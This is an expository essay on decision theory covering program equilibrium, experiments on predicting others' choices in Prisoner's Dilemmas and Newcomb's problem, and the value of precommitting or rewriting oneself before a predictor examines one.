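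The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2026), Oesterheld points out that the logic would be the same if the labels "cooperate" and "defect" were swapped. Two programs that defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would both defect. Löb's theorem therefore guarantees whichever outcome the programs try to prove. It doesn't make cooperation rational in itself, and the programs' designers have to choose the good outcome.

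A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so a practical FairBot needs a limit on proof length. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that two such FairBots cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. If the limits are too low for them to complete any proof, they defect. Two equals can therefore predict each other with finite effort, although Oesterheld doubts that one can prove much about the complicated programs people use in practice. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a model of well-founded beliefs about another agent, but nobody has shown that the result carries over to such beliefs in general.

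FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs. The first, in PA, shows that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot. The second, in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, shows that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. The second proof needs the added axiom because FairBot defects when there is no proof that its opponent will cooperate, and PA alone cannot show that no such proof exists.

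An inconsistent system can prove anything, so these programs would cooperate with every opponent if PA were inconsistent. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) proposes a program that searches at the same time for a proof that it should cooperate and a proof that it should defect, and acts on the first it finds. If PA were inconsistent, its choice would depend on the order of the search. "Should cooperate" means that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, and "should defect" means that a proof that the opponent defects comes earlier in the search than a proof that the program itself defects. The program cooperates with itself and defects against one that always defects, but like FairBot it does not exploit one that always cooperates. The writer found the two conditions by testing many possibilities on a computer and gives no independent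 reason for them, so the proposal does more to show that such a program can exist than to explain how an agent ought to reason.

### Ending the regress by chance

Oesterheld's own method keeps the simulation but ensures that it ends. With a small probability e, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each level has a chance e of cooperating without simulating, so the chain eventually ends with a program that cooperates. Each earlier program then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate.

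The average number of nested simulations is (1 − e)/e, which is 99 when e is 0.01 and 999 when e is 0.001. A smaller e makes the programs slower but also harder to exploit, since e is the probability that they cooperate with an opponent who always defects. FairBot never cooperates with such an opponent, and the effort it spends on its proof doesn't depend on a parameter like e. Oesterheld agrees with Filan that long chains of simulations are wasteful, but notes that a program could skip most of the steps by analysing the code first.

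The other player has a reason to cooperate as long as e is not too large. In Oesterheld's example, each player can either add 1 to her own payoff or add 3 to the other's. Suppose she submits a program that cooperates with probability q. His program then cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q, so her average payoff is

3 × [e + (1 − e)q] + (1 − q)

If e is below 2/3, this rises with q, so she does best to cooperate every time. More generally, if cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, the condition is e < 1 − c/b. With Lewis's sums, that holds for any e below 0.999.

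In effect, Oesterheld's program is a fallible predictor that always responds correctly to a cooperator and responds correctly to a defector with probability 1 − e. Putting these accuracies into EDT's condition for cooperating gives the same limit on e. A causal theorist can accept this limit too, because the player's choice of program affects the result when the other program simulates hers.

Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. He is not sure this is a fault. A strategic opponent might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator, a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, and further programs that each check how a player treats the previous one. A player who meets the unconditional cooperator may then be in a simulation run by one of the other programs, which would not cooperate with her if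 she defected. If the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, no other program is simulating her, and she would do better to defect.

Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two methods are also compatible. He explains the idea to Filan with a simple proof-based program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". It can easily prove this about the simulating program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, and so is certain to cooperate with an opponent that cooperates. Both programs therefore cooperate, so two players can cooperate without having agreed on which kind of program to submit.

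## How well people predict one another, and what they choose when predicted

With the usual sums in the boxes, EDT recommends one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, EDT recommends cooperating only if the other player matches the chooser's act more than about three quarters of the time. Several groups of psychologists and economists have measured how well people predict each other, and others have studied what people choose when they think someone has predicted them.

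### Forecasting a stranger's choice

In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan brought 99 people into a laboratory in groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that a Prisoner's Dilemma would follow. Each person then played once with each of the other two and forecast what both would do, which gave 198 forecasts. A player earned $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 if both cooperated, $1 if both defected and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem trustworthy during the conversation, but the forecasts were still better than chance.

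Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with two later ones by other researchers and three of their own. The six studies involved about 700 people and nearly 1,400 forecasts. In each, students talked in pairs or in groups of three or four for 10 to 30 minutes before they played.

Many people cooperate in these games, so a guesser can often be right without any skill. In the first of their own studies, Sparks and colleagues found that players who already knew each other guessed right 70% of the time, while guesses unrelated to the partner's choice would have been right 74.5% of the time.

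The researchers therefore used an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a guesser forecasts cooperation for a cooperator with the odds that she forecasts it for a defector. Let r₁ be the probability that the forecast is right given that the player cooperates, and r₂ the probability that it is right given that she defects. Then

odds ratio = [r₁ / (1 − r₁)] × [r₂ / (1 − r₂)]

An odds ratio of 1 means that the forecasts carry no information. If guessers are equally accurate with both kinds of player, their accuracy is √(odds ratio) / (1 + √(odds ratio)), which can be compared with the level of matching that EDT requires in each game.

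| Study | Odds ratio | Accuracy, if equal for both choices | Matching that EDT requires in that game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 2.58 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 2.19 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| All six studies combined | 2.19 | 0.60 | 0.75 or 0.84 |

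The combined estimate's 95% confidence interval corresponds to accuracies from about 0.54 to 0.65, and the studies differ by more than sampling error would explain. The one clear failure, the first study by Sparks and colleagues, had the largest groups, so each player had less chance to get to know the others. But the researchers had modelled it closely on the 1993 experiment and expected it to succeed.

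Guessers forecast cooperation too often, so they recognised cooperators more reliably than defectors. If they recognise 80% of cooperators, for example, an odds ratio of 2.19 implies that they recognise only about 35% of defectors. Unequal accuracies don't help EDT's case for cooperating. With the 1993 payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if the two accuracies, r₁ and r₂, sum to more than 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.19, their sum is at most 1.19, and it is highest when they are equal. A sum above 1.5 would require an odds ratio of at least 9.

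Even this comparison favors cooperation, since it assumes that the partner cooperates if she expects the other player to cooperate and defects if she expects the other player to defect. If she sometimes defects against a person she expects to cooperate, the forecast links their choices less closely. A conversation can link their choices in other ways, for example if both players promise to cooperate and keep their word. But the forecasts strangers make after talking for half an hour fall well short of the accuracy that EDT requires in these games.

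Newcomb's problem requires much less accuracy. Suppose someone who had talked to you for half an hour could predict your choice of boxes as well as these students predicted each other's play. At an accuracy of 0.60, one-boxing would have an expected value $199,000 higher than two-boxing under EDT. However, nobody in these studies predicted a choice of boxes, and a tendency to cooperate may be easier to see in a person's manner than her views on decision theory are.

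### Whether people face such problems every day

Some defenders of policy-based theories argue that Newcomb's problem is common in ordinary life because people constantly reveal how they make decisions through their expressions, posture, tone of voice and habits. Other people use these signs to decide whom to hire, live with or trust. On this view, the perfect predictor is only the clearest case, and an impression that is often wrong still creates the problem if it correlates with what the person later does.

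A job interview illustrates the argument. A candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000 to her, however she then behaves. One who comes across as shy doesn't get it, and if she then tries to be bold, the interviewer laughs at her, which is as bad for her as losing $10. People who are going to be bold tend to look confident when they walk in. CDT recommends being timid, because boldness can't change the impression the interviewer has already formed and may get her laughed at. EDT recommends being bold if that raises the probability that she looked confident by as little as 0.01 percentage points.

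The experiments support the first step of this argument. After a short conversation, people can tell something about how a stranger will act, even when the stranger gains by misleading them. They probably learn less from a glance. Sparks and colleagues note that forecasts seem less accurate when people judge from photographs or videos, or when the players did not know during the conversation that a game would follow.

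*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible evolutionary arms race between the ability to read others and the ability to deceive them. Selection would favour both abilities, because better readers are cheated less and better deceivers gain more by cheating. Neither side need win, so there is no general reason to expect people's intentions to become easy to read.

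The data do not show that people often face choices on which EDT and CDT disagree. If a person who cooperates gives up a third or half as much as the other person gains, as might happen in ordinary favours, EDT recommends cooperating only when matching is above about 0.67 or 0.75, respectively. An accuracy of 0.60 is too low for either. A player also knows things about herself that the observer does not. If she has decided to defect and spent the conversation hiding it, she already has much of the evidence her act would provide about the impression she made.

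Functional decision theory recommends cooperating only if the partner's prediction relies on signs that would have been different had the person decided differently. If kind people tend to have friendly faces and also tend to cooperate, a partner who predicts from the face is relying on a trait that would be the same whatever the person decided. The forecasting experiments measured whether people predicted correctly, so they cannot show which kind of sign the predictions relied on.

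People who cooperate may also care about things other than money. They may like their partner after talking for half an hour, or worry about meeting her again on campus. In the third study by Sparks and colleagues, players knew their partners would learn what they had done. Someone who cares about these things may have good reason to cooperate under CDT too.

### Shafir and Tversky's bonus question

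The best-known experiment on Newcomb's problem itself came at the end of a study of the Prisoner's Dilemma. After 40 participants had answered several dozen questions about such dilemmas, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offered them one more chance to earn points. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 points or nothing. The researchers said that a program from MIT had predicted each participant's choice from their earlier answers. They also told them that 92% of the people who had taken only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who had taken both.

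These figures give the accuracy for each choice separately, 92% for one-boxers and 83% for two-boxers, so participants did not have to guess what "usually right" meant. The expected points under EDT are:

- one box: 0.92 × 250 = 230
- both boxes: 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5

Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) took one box and 14 took both.

Neal points out that this was not a real Newcomb problem, since no such program existed. The points at stake were worth about a dollar, so participants had little reason to question the claim about the program's record, and they may have cared about something other than the money, such as the fun of testing the program. They also spent little time on the choice, since the whole session took about 40 minutes. Nobody knows whether they thought the stated accuracy applied to them in particular.

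Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers from their earlier answers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. If a real program achieved them, EDT would still favour one box, by 175 points to 92.5. A modestly accurate predictor of this kind seems feasible, although the evidence comes from one small group.

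In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky treat the one-boxers as an example of "nonconsequential" reasoning, in which people fail to think through what they would do in each possible case. Their main evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some participants defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether she had cooperated or defected, but cooperated when they did not know it. Shafir and Tversky suggest that such people engage in "quasi-magical thinking", meaning that they act as if their choice could influence the other player's, without believing that it can.

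EDT recommends this pattern to a player who is confident enough that the other person decides as she does, because her own choice is evidence about the other's move only until she learns that move. The pattern therefore does not by itself show a mistake. Shafir and Tversky's description fits people who did not reason at all, but the choices alone can't distinguish them from people who reasoned evidentially.

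### How much the wording matters

Earlier polls had also found more one-boxers than two-boxers. In the first controlled experiment, which MacCrimmon and Larson ran in 1979, 17 of 19 participants chose one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two larger experiments with opposite results. Participants imagined themselves on a game show where the host offers them $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without an error has already put $1 million into their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse, which is equivalent to taking one box.

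| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People whose answers counted | 99 | 92 |
| Refused the $1,000 (one-boxing) | 84 (84.8%) | 31 (33.7%) |
| Took the $1,000 (two-boxing) | 15 (15.2%) | 61 (66.3%) |

The researchers had changed three things between the two experiments. In the second, they told participants that the machine collected information about people before they came to the show, to discourage the idea that it could see the future. In the first, they checked participants' understanding with two questions about cases in which the machine was right, while in the second they also asked about cases in which it was wrong. They also recruited participants for the two experiments through different websites.

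The researchers think the questions mattered most, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked and still found a majority for one box. They argue that people treat a very strong correlation as a causal link, and that thinking about a wrong prediction reminds them that the money is already either in the account or not, so they take the $1,000. This is plausible, but the experiments changed everything at once, so they can't show how much each change contributed. An evidentialist could also object that the extra questions drew attention to two outcomes that had not happened once in two million predictions. And in each experiment the researchers excluded about 71% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing checks that differed between the two versions, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

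The number of people who choose an option does not show whether it is rational. If it did, one-boxing would have been rational in the first experiment and two-boxing in the second, although the payoffs and the machine's record were the same. Philosophers have no majority view to defer to either. In a 2020 survey by Bourget and Chalmers, about 31% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40% towards two-boxing. The rest were undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or had another view.

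A causal theorist takes the $1,000 but would be glad to learn that she had refused it, because that would be a sign that she was rich. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. Most of them had therefore reached the causal theorist's verdict without distinguishing, as she does, between a good act and good news, though some may simply have wanted to hear that they had acted sensibly.

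### When the predictor is an AI or a human expert

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,305 people. In the main task, one box always held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing. Participants heard that an AI system had already predicted their choice, but not how accurate it was. For a comparison group, a random device filled the second box.

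With these sums, EDT requires an accuracy of 0.667 to recommend one-boxing. When the device is random, both theories recommend taking both boxes, so anyone who takes only one gives up a dollar for nothing.

| | Took one box: random device | Took one box: AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Second experiment, no interaction | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Second experiment, with interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% |

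Some people therefore took one box even when nobody had predicted anything, and mentioning an AI raised the share taking one box by 15 to 30 percentage points. In the second experiment, of 601 people, some participants first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that asked about their attitudes to luck and risk, then claimed to know what they would do next. The conversation made no detectable difference.

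The AI made no real predictions. In the first experiment the program always "forecast" one-boxing, so one-boxers received $3 and two-boxers $4. Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced average earnings across the first two experiments by 10.7% if the second box was always full and by 42.9% if it was always empty.

Participants in the second experiment also estimated, on average, that the AI would predict their choice correctly about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 on average and both are worth $2.14, so EDT recommends taking both. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates, so greater confidence in the AI does not explain who took one box. More than 40% of participants took one box, which counts against Nozick's claim that everyone would take both at an accuracy of 0.6, especially since the ratio between the two sums favored taking one box much less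 than the ratio he had in mind.

Naito and Shirado explain the difference by saying that an AI predictor shifts people from causal towards evidential reasoning. Their statistical model, which mixes the two, fits the choices better than a purely causal model but only slightly better than a purely evidential one. The participants' own explanations suggest another reason for taking one box. Of the six one-boxers whose comments the researchers print, three tried to outwit the AI. They expected it to forecast the safe choice of both boxes, so they took only the second. But if the AI had forecast both, that box would have been empty and they would have received nothing. They had misunderstood the payoffs or lost track of them, and neither causal nor evidential reasoning supports their choice.

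A third experiment compared AI and human predictors. Its 303 participants read three stories about everyday decisions. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, and it chose to do so only if it predicted that you would not pursue interviews elsewhere. You must now accept or decline an interview with another firm. Declining corresponds to one-boxing. Across the three stories, people made the one-boxing choice 10.6% of the time when there was no predictor, 26.7% when the predictor was an AI and 36.6% when it was a human, such as an experienced personnel manager.

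People may therefore respond at least as strongly to a forecast by another person as to one by a machine. But the choices were hypothetical, and some participants disliked a company using AI in hiring, which could have led them to accept the other interview. One participant declined it to avoid jeopardising the first company's offer, even though in the story nothing could now affect that company's decision.

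In the last experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the AI's forecast after each round. The AI always forecast one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half. The rate of one-boxing stayed roughly steady in the first group but fell to 30.6% by the final round in the second, where one-boxers kept finding an empty box. That is still twice the rate among people who faced a random device in the second experiment, although those people chose only once.

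The forecasts became more accurate as more people in the second group learned about the boxes and switched to taking both. Across the two groups, the share of correct forecasts rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, even though the program gave each person the same forecast every time. Someone who saw only this record might wrongly conclude that the AI was learning to predict people.

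## Changing oneself before the prediction is made

In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, participants heard about the boxes only after they had given the answers on which the prediction was supposedly based. A person who hears about them earlier can also change herself before the predictor examines her. CDT recommends taking both boxes no matter how accurate the predictor is, but it often recommends becoming a one-boxer before being examined.

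### Burgess's two stages

In 2004 the philosopher Simon Burgess divided Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered all the information it will use. In the first stage, the chooser can still influence whether the predictor fills the opaque box, so Burgess advises her to commit to one-boxing. In the second she no longer can, and he thinks she should take both boxes.

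The second stage begins once the predictor has examined the agent, which may be well before it fills the box. Suppose it scans her brain on Monday and fills the box on Friday based on that scan. On Thursday the box is still empty, but she is already in the second stage, because nothing she does now will affect what goes into it.

Burgess treats the prediction and the choice as effects of a common cause, such as the state of the agent's brain when the predictor examines it. Committing in the first stage changes this cause and therefore both effects, but a choice in the second stage is only evidence of what the cause was.

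Someone who follows Burgess's advice from the start will take one box, but Burgess thinks anyone who reaches the second stage uncommitted should take both. He adds that the second stage hardly matters in practice, because nearly all the money depends on the first. He is right about the money, but in the standard problem the chooser learns about the boxes only in the second stage, and followers of EDT will still disagree with him about what the chooser should do then.

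### What a binding change is worth

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz, himself a two-boxer, calls it uncontroversial that a person who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. By binding he means turning one's future self into a kind of automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision.

Take a follower of CDT who knows that she will take both boxes if she stays as she is. Suppose the predictor has accuracy R and is as accurate about people who have bound themselves as about anyone else. If she does nothing, her box is full with probability 1 − R and she takes both, which is worth (1 − R) × M + K. If she binds herself, it is full with probability R and she takes one, which is worth R × M. Binding pays when

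(2R − 1) × M > K

With the usual sums, this means an accuracy above 0.5005, the same threshold that EDT gives for taking one box. At R = 0.6, binding herself to take one box has an expected value of $600,000, compared with $401,000 for staying as she is, so she should pay up to $199,000 for the change. Nozick said that everyone would take both boxes at this accuracy. A causal theorist can agree with him about the choice and still pay beforehand to bind herself to taking only one.

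The formula is the same as EDT's, but 2R − 1 now measures the effect of the agent's policy on the chance of a full box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent's policy affects the box only on tails, which has probability 0.5. This equals 2R − 1, since the predictor's accuracy R is 0.75. A policy of one-boxing therefore raises the chance of a full box from 0.25 to 0.75, and its expected payoff is $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing.

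A commitment may affect the prediction much less than the predictor's accuracy suggests. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing, judged from any time after her birth. She therefore has no reason to bind herself, however accurate the predictor is. More generally, if the change raises the chance of a full box by e, it is worth making when e × M > K. An effect of one percentage point gives a net expected gain of $9,000.

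With some predictors, changing something else about oneself would work better than resolving to take one box. In the story Neal retells, Cassandra asks the graduate student only whether she studies philosophy. Resolving to take one box won't help the student, but leaving her course before Cassandra asks might. If Cassandra expects everyone outside philosophy to take one box, the student can then take both and collect $1,001,000.

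### Making the change hold

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines people who have evolved the ability to make resolutions that they can't reconsider. Someone without this ability can use a contract. Suppose she promises before the examination to pay a friend $1,001 if she takes both boxes. Taking the transparent box will then cost her a dollar more than it contains, so CDT will recommend leaving it, and she won't have to pay the friend anything.

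Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a causal agent who, before the predictor arrives, pays an assistant to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the thousand behind. She might pay as much as $100,000 for this, which is worthwhile by her own calculation if the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.55. Once the predictor has examined her, she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away so that she can take the extra $1,000. If the predictor foresaw this, the opaque box is empty and she has wasted the first payment. She should therefore buy only a commitment that would cost her more than $1,000 to undo.

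A person may also want to change herself even if she isn't sure she will ever meet the predictor. At R = 0.6, the change is worth $199 if she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting it. Yudkowsky allows for an agent who values clear thinking for its own sake and refuses to change whatever it costs her. If she is certain to face the boxes at the same R, she must value her way of thinking at more than $199,000.

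The change becomes more valuable if the situation recurs. In *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a causal theorist works in a building full of electrical outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it gives him a shock when he does and would give him a worse one if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it is harmless and would play a pleasant melody if he did. Touching is better in both cases, so he touches every outlet he passes, gets a shock each time and never hears the melody. One reply that Elga lists for causal theorists is that everyone should agree he would benefit from becoming someone who leaves the outlets alone. On this reply, he may be foolish not to change himself or find another job, but that is no objection to CDT.

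Schwarz is less sure about binding oneself to one-boxing when one doesn't know which problem one will face. In a case he calls "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon offers the usual two boxes but has filled the opaque one only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon. People who have bound themselves to one-boxing in the original problem mostly get $1,000, and the others mostly get $1,001,000.

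Suppose someone thinks she has a chance m of meeting Newcomb's predictor and a chance n of meeting the demon, each 60% accurate. Binding herself gains her an expected $199,000 × m and loses her an expected $200,000 × n, so it pays only if m is more than about 0.5% larger than n. A commenter on Schwarz's post thought this condition easy to meet, because people constantly reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about morality, integrity and their reputations, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems at all.

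Yudkowsky, who defends FDT, counts a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on how a person is disposed to behave in some situation. The demon's rule meets this test, which weakens any complaint from FDT's defenders that the demon is unfair. Schwarz's example shows that no disposition does best in every situation, but it gives a person little reason not to change herself if she has heard of a predictor like Newcomb's and has no reason to expect the demon.

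### Rewriting oneself too late

Suppose a computer program follows CDT. A predictor examines it on Monday, the program gains the power to rewrite itself on Tuesday, and it faces the boxes on Friday. The predictor knows on Monday that the program will be able to rewrite itself and can work out how it will do so.

1. On Tuesday, the program asks which rule for Friday would have the best effects.
2. Nothing it writes on Tuesday can affect what the predictor learned on Monday, so the box is equally likely to be full under either rule.
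3. Taking both boxes is better by K, so the program writes that rule.
4. The predictor foresaw this on Monday and left the box empty.
5. On Friday the program takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

If the predictor had examined the program on Wednesday, the program would have written a rule for one-boxing and received the million. A program that doesn't know when the predictor will examine it should therefore write a rule to take one box if the prediction is based on its state after Tuesday's rewrite, and both boxes otherwise.

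Programs that leave out the exception for earlier examinations end up richer, because the predictor foresees the simpler rule and fills the box on Monday. But a program that follows CDT cannot count this in the simpler rule's favour, because Tuesday's rewrite does not cause Monday's forecast. If the program reasoned from what the predictor must have foreseen, it would already take one box without rewriting anything.

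Yudkowsky presents the same problem with a causal agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. He reports that supporters of policy-based theories call the result "Son-of-CDT". He objects that the 7 a.m. cut-off has nothing to do with how well the predictor can foresee the choice. Examinations at 6 a.m. and 8 a.m. may support equally accurate forecasts, and the agent reaches the boxes with the same decision procedure either way, yet its choice depends on whether the examination came before or after 7 a.m. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it would cooperate with a copy of itself made after 7 a.m. and defect against one made earlier, even though the earlier copy rewrites itself in the same way at 7 a.m.

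He compares this to a rule that tells people to weigh the evidence on every subject except those involving Fred from accounting, whom they should always believe. Most people would be suspicious of such a rule because of the exception, and he thinks they should also be suspicious of a theory of choice that recommends one procedure before a certain moment and another after it.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* says the moment when the program rewrites itself has "magical significance" and that any agents it later creates will keep the same cutoff date. Two programs with identical abilities can therefore behave differently indefinitely. Suppose one first rewrote itself on Tuesday and the other on Thursday, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time examined both on Wednesday. The first takes one box and averages $900,000, while the second takes both and averages $101,000.

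A causal theorist can answer that the date isn't arbitrary for the program that does the rewriting, because it separates what the rewrite can affect from what it can't, just as a smoke alarm installed on Tuesday can't help with a fire on Monday. The date is harder to justify to the rewritten program on Friday, when it one-boxes if it was examined on Wednesday and two-boxes if it was examined on Monday. If Friday's act is judged by its effects, one-boxing after the Wednesday examination loses $1,000. Two-boxing after the Monday examination loses far more if the standard is which policy does best against an accurate predictor, so neither standard justifies both choices.

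The problem is smaller when the program is unsure whether the examination came before or after the rewrite. Suppose it will never find out, and assigns probability m to the examination having come after. CDT then recommends a rule of one-boxing when m × (2R − 1) × M > K. If R is 0.9, the threshold for m is about 0.13%, so the timing does great harm only when the program is almost certain that the examination came before the rewrite.

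An agent that gets the chance to change itself too late can also lose more than a million dollars. In a version of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail story, the researcher copies the trading program's code before the program can rewrite itself, and decides afterwards whether to release his virus. A rewrite can't change the copy he already has, so under CDT the program doesn't adopt a policy of refusing to pay. He foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

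EDT can also recommend different choices at different times. Yudkowsky imagines an experiment in which half the participants drink a soda that makes them want chocolate ice cream without realising it, and the other half drink one that makes them want vanilla. Those who had the chocolate soda later receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla receives $1,000. Among past participants, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. Once she has drunk her soda, a follower of EDT chooses chocolate, because it is worth $900,000 and vanilla only $101,000. Before drinking it, she would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment at that point is not evidence of which soda she will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she should pay up to $1,000 to stop herself from following EDT later.

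### Four ways of seeming to be a one-boxer

A chooser who wants the predictor to expect one-boxing can do several things that look alike from the outside. One is to bind herself, so that she has nothing left to decide when she reaches the boxes.

She can also change what she wants. Suppose a hypnotist gives her such a distaste for the transparent box that she would pay $1,500 to avoid taking it. She still makes a decision on the day, but both CDT and EDT now recommend taking one box, since the thousand dollars no longer makes up for the distaste. She no longer meets Neal's condition that the chooser cares only about the money, so she no longer faces Newcomb's problem in his sense. Judged by money alone, which was all she cared about before the hypnosis, the change is worth exactly as much as binding.

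A third possibility is to form a sincere intention that she remains free to revise. In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He pays for the intention alone, so by the afternoon you already know whether you have the money, and drinking won't change that. You have a very good reason to form the intention but apparently none to carry it out. If you see this at midnight, you may be unable to form the intention.

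Viger, Hoefer and Viger compare a rational decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has left the club. They use the comparison to argue for one-boxing, but it also helps explain what a sincere intention to take one box requires. A golfer who plans to stop as soon as she hits the ball makes a different swing. Likewise, a chooser who already plans to take both boxes does not intend to take one, whatever she tells herself when the predictor examines her.

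Her remaining option is to pretend to be a one-boxer while intending to take both boxes. The table shows her winnings against three kinds of predictor, assuming that each is always right about what it looks at.

| State at the examination | What she does later | Predictor judges from outward behaviour | Predictor reads her present intention | Predictor also foresees changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
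| Bound to one box | Takes one | M | M | M |
| Prefers to leave the thousand | Takes one | M | M | M |
| Sincerely intends one box and keeps to it | Takes one | M | M | M |
| Sincerely intends one box but changes her mind | Takes both | M + K | M + K | K |
| Pretends to intend one box | Takes both | M + K | K | K |

### Planning to take both boxes after all

The most profitable plan would be to present a one-boxing state at the examination and then take both boxes. It has to work almost every time to be worth trying. Let R be the chance of a full box for someone who will keep to one-boxing, and let d now be the chance for someone who will reverse. Keeping to one box is worth R × M and reversing is worth d × M + K, so reversal pays only when

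R − d < K/M

With the usual sums, reversal gains money on average only if it lowers the chance of a full box by less than 0.1 percentage points. The table shows the results when R is 0.9, so that someone who keeps to one box averages $900,000.

| Chance of a full box for a reverser (d) | Average winnings | Gain or loss from reversing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $901,000 | +$1,000 |
| 0.899 | $900,000 | $0 |
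| 0.89 | $891,000 | −$9,000 |
| 0.5 | $501,000 | −$399,000 |
| 0.1 | $101,000 | −$799,000 |

A successful reversal gains her at most the thousand in the transparent box, but she loses the million if the predictor detects her plan to reverse.

If the predictor reads only her present state, changing her mind after the examination doesn't affect the forecast, so d equals R and reversing gains the full $1,000. However, a plan to reverse is part of her present state, so a predictor that can read her intentions will find it. To avoid this, she would have to arrange to change her mind later and be unaware of the arrangement when she is examined. For example, she might ask a friend to send her a persuasive defence of two-boxing on Tuesday, then take a drug that makes her forget the request. At Monday's examination she would sincerely intend to take one box.

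A predictor that reads only present intentions can keep a good record only if few people change their minds. Of 1,000 hypothetical choosers, 500 intend to take one box when they are examined, and 500 intend to take both. If 50 of the intended one-boxers later take both, a predictor that reads intentions perfectly is right about 500 of the 550 two-boxers, or 91%. If a chooser knows that this many people change their minds but that the predictor is right about 99% of two-boxers, she can infer that it foresees at least 89% of the changes, so she should expect it to foresee hers.

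Suppose that a predictor fills the box for 90% of people who keep to one-boxing. It fills the box equally often for reversers whose plans it doesn't detect, but never for those whose plans it detects. Reversing then pays only if the predictor detects fewer than about one in 900 reversers. If it detects one in 500, reversers average $800 less than people who keep to one-boxing, and if it detects half, they average $449,000 less. A predictor with the same accuracy R for reversers as for everyone else fills the box for them with probability 1 − R, so they do no better than people who intended to take both boxes all along.

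Few choosers could have good evidence that detection is so rare. Someone who starts by treating every detection rate as equally likely would have to see about 1,000 reversers in a row go undetected before her estimate fell to 0.1%.

### Convincing a peer

A peer who has to judge sincerity from a conversation makes many mistakes, but pretending to be a one-boxer still earns less on average than being one when the opaque box may hold far more than the transparent box. If the peer judged both sincere one-boxers and pretenders with about 60% accuracy, which Sparks and colleagues found for forecasts of cooperation, a sincere one-boxer would average $600,000 and a pretender $401,000. Pretenders would also do worse with an equally skilled but overly trusting peer. If that peer recognised 80% of sincere one-boxers but only about 35% of pretenders, the sincere would average $800,000 and pretenders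 $651,000.

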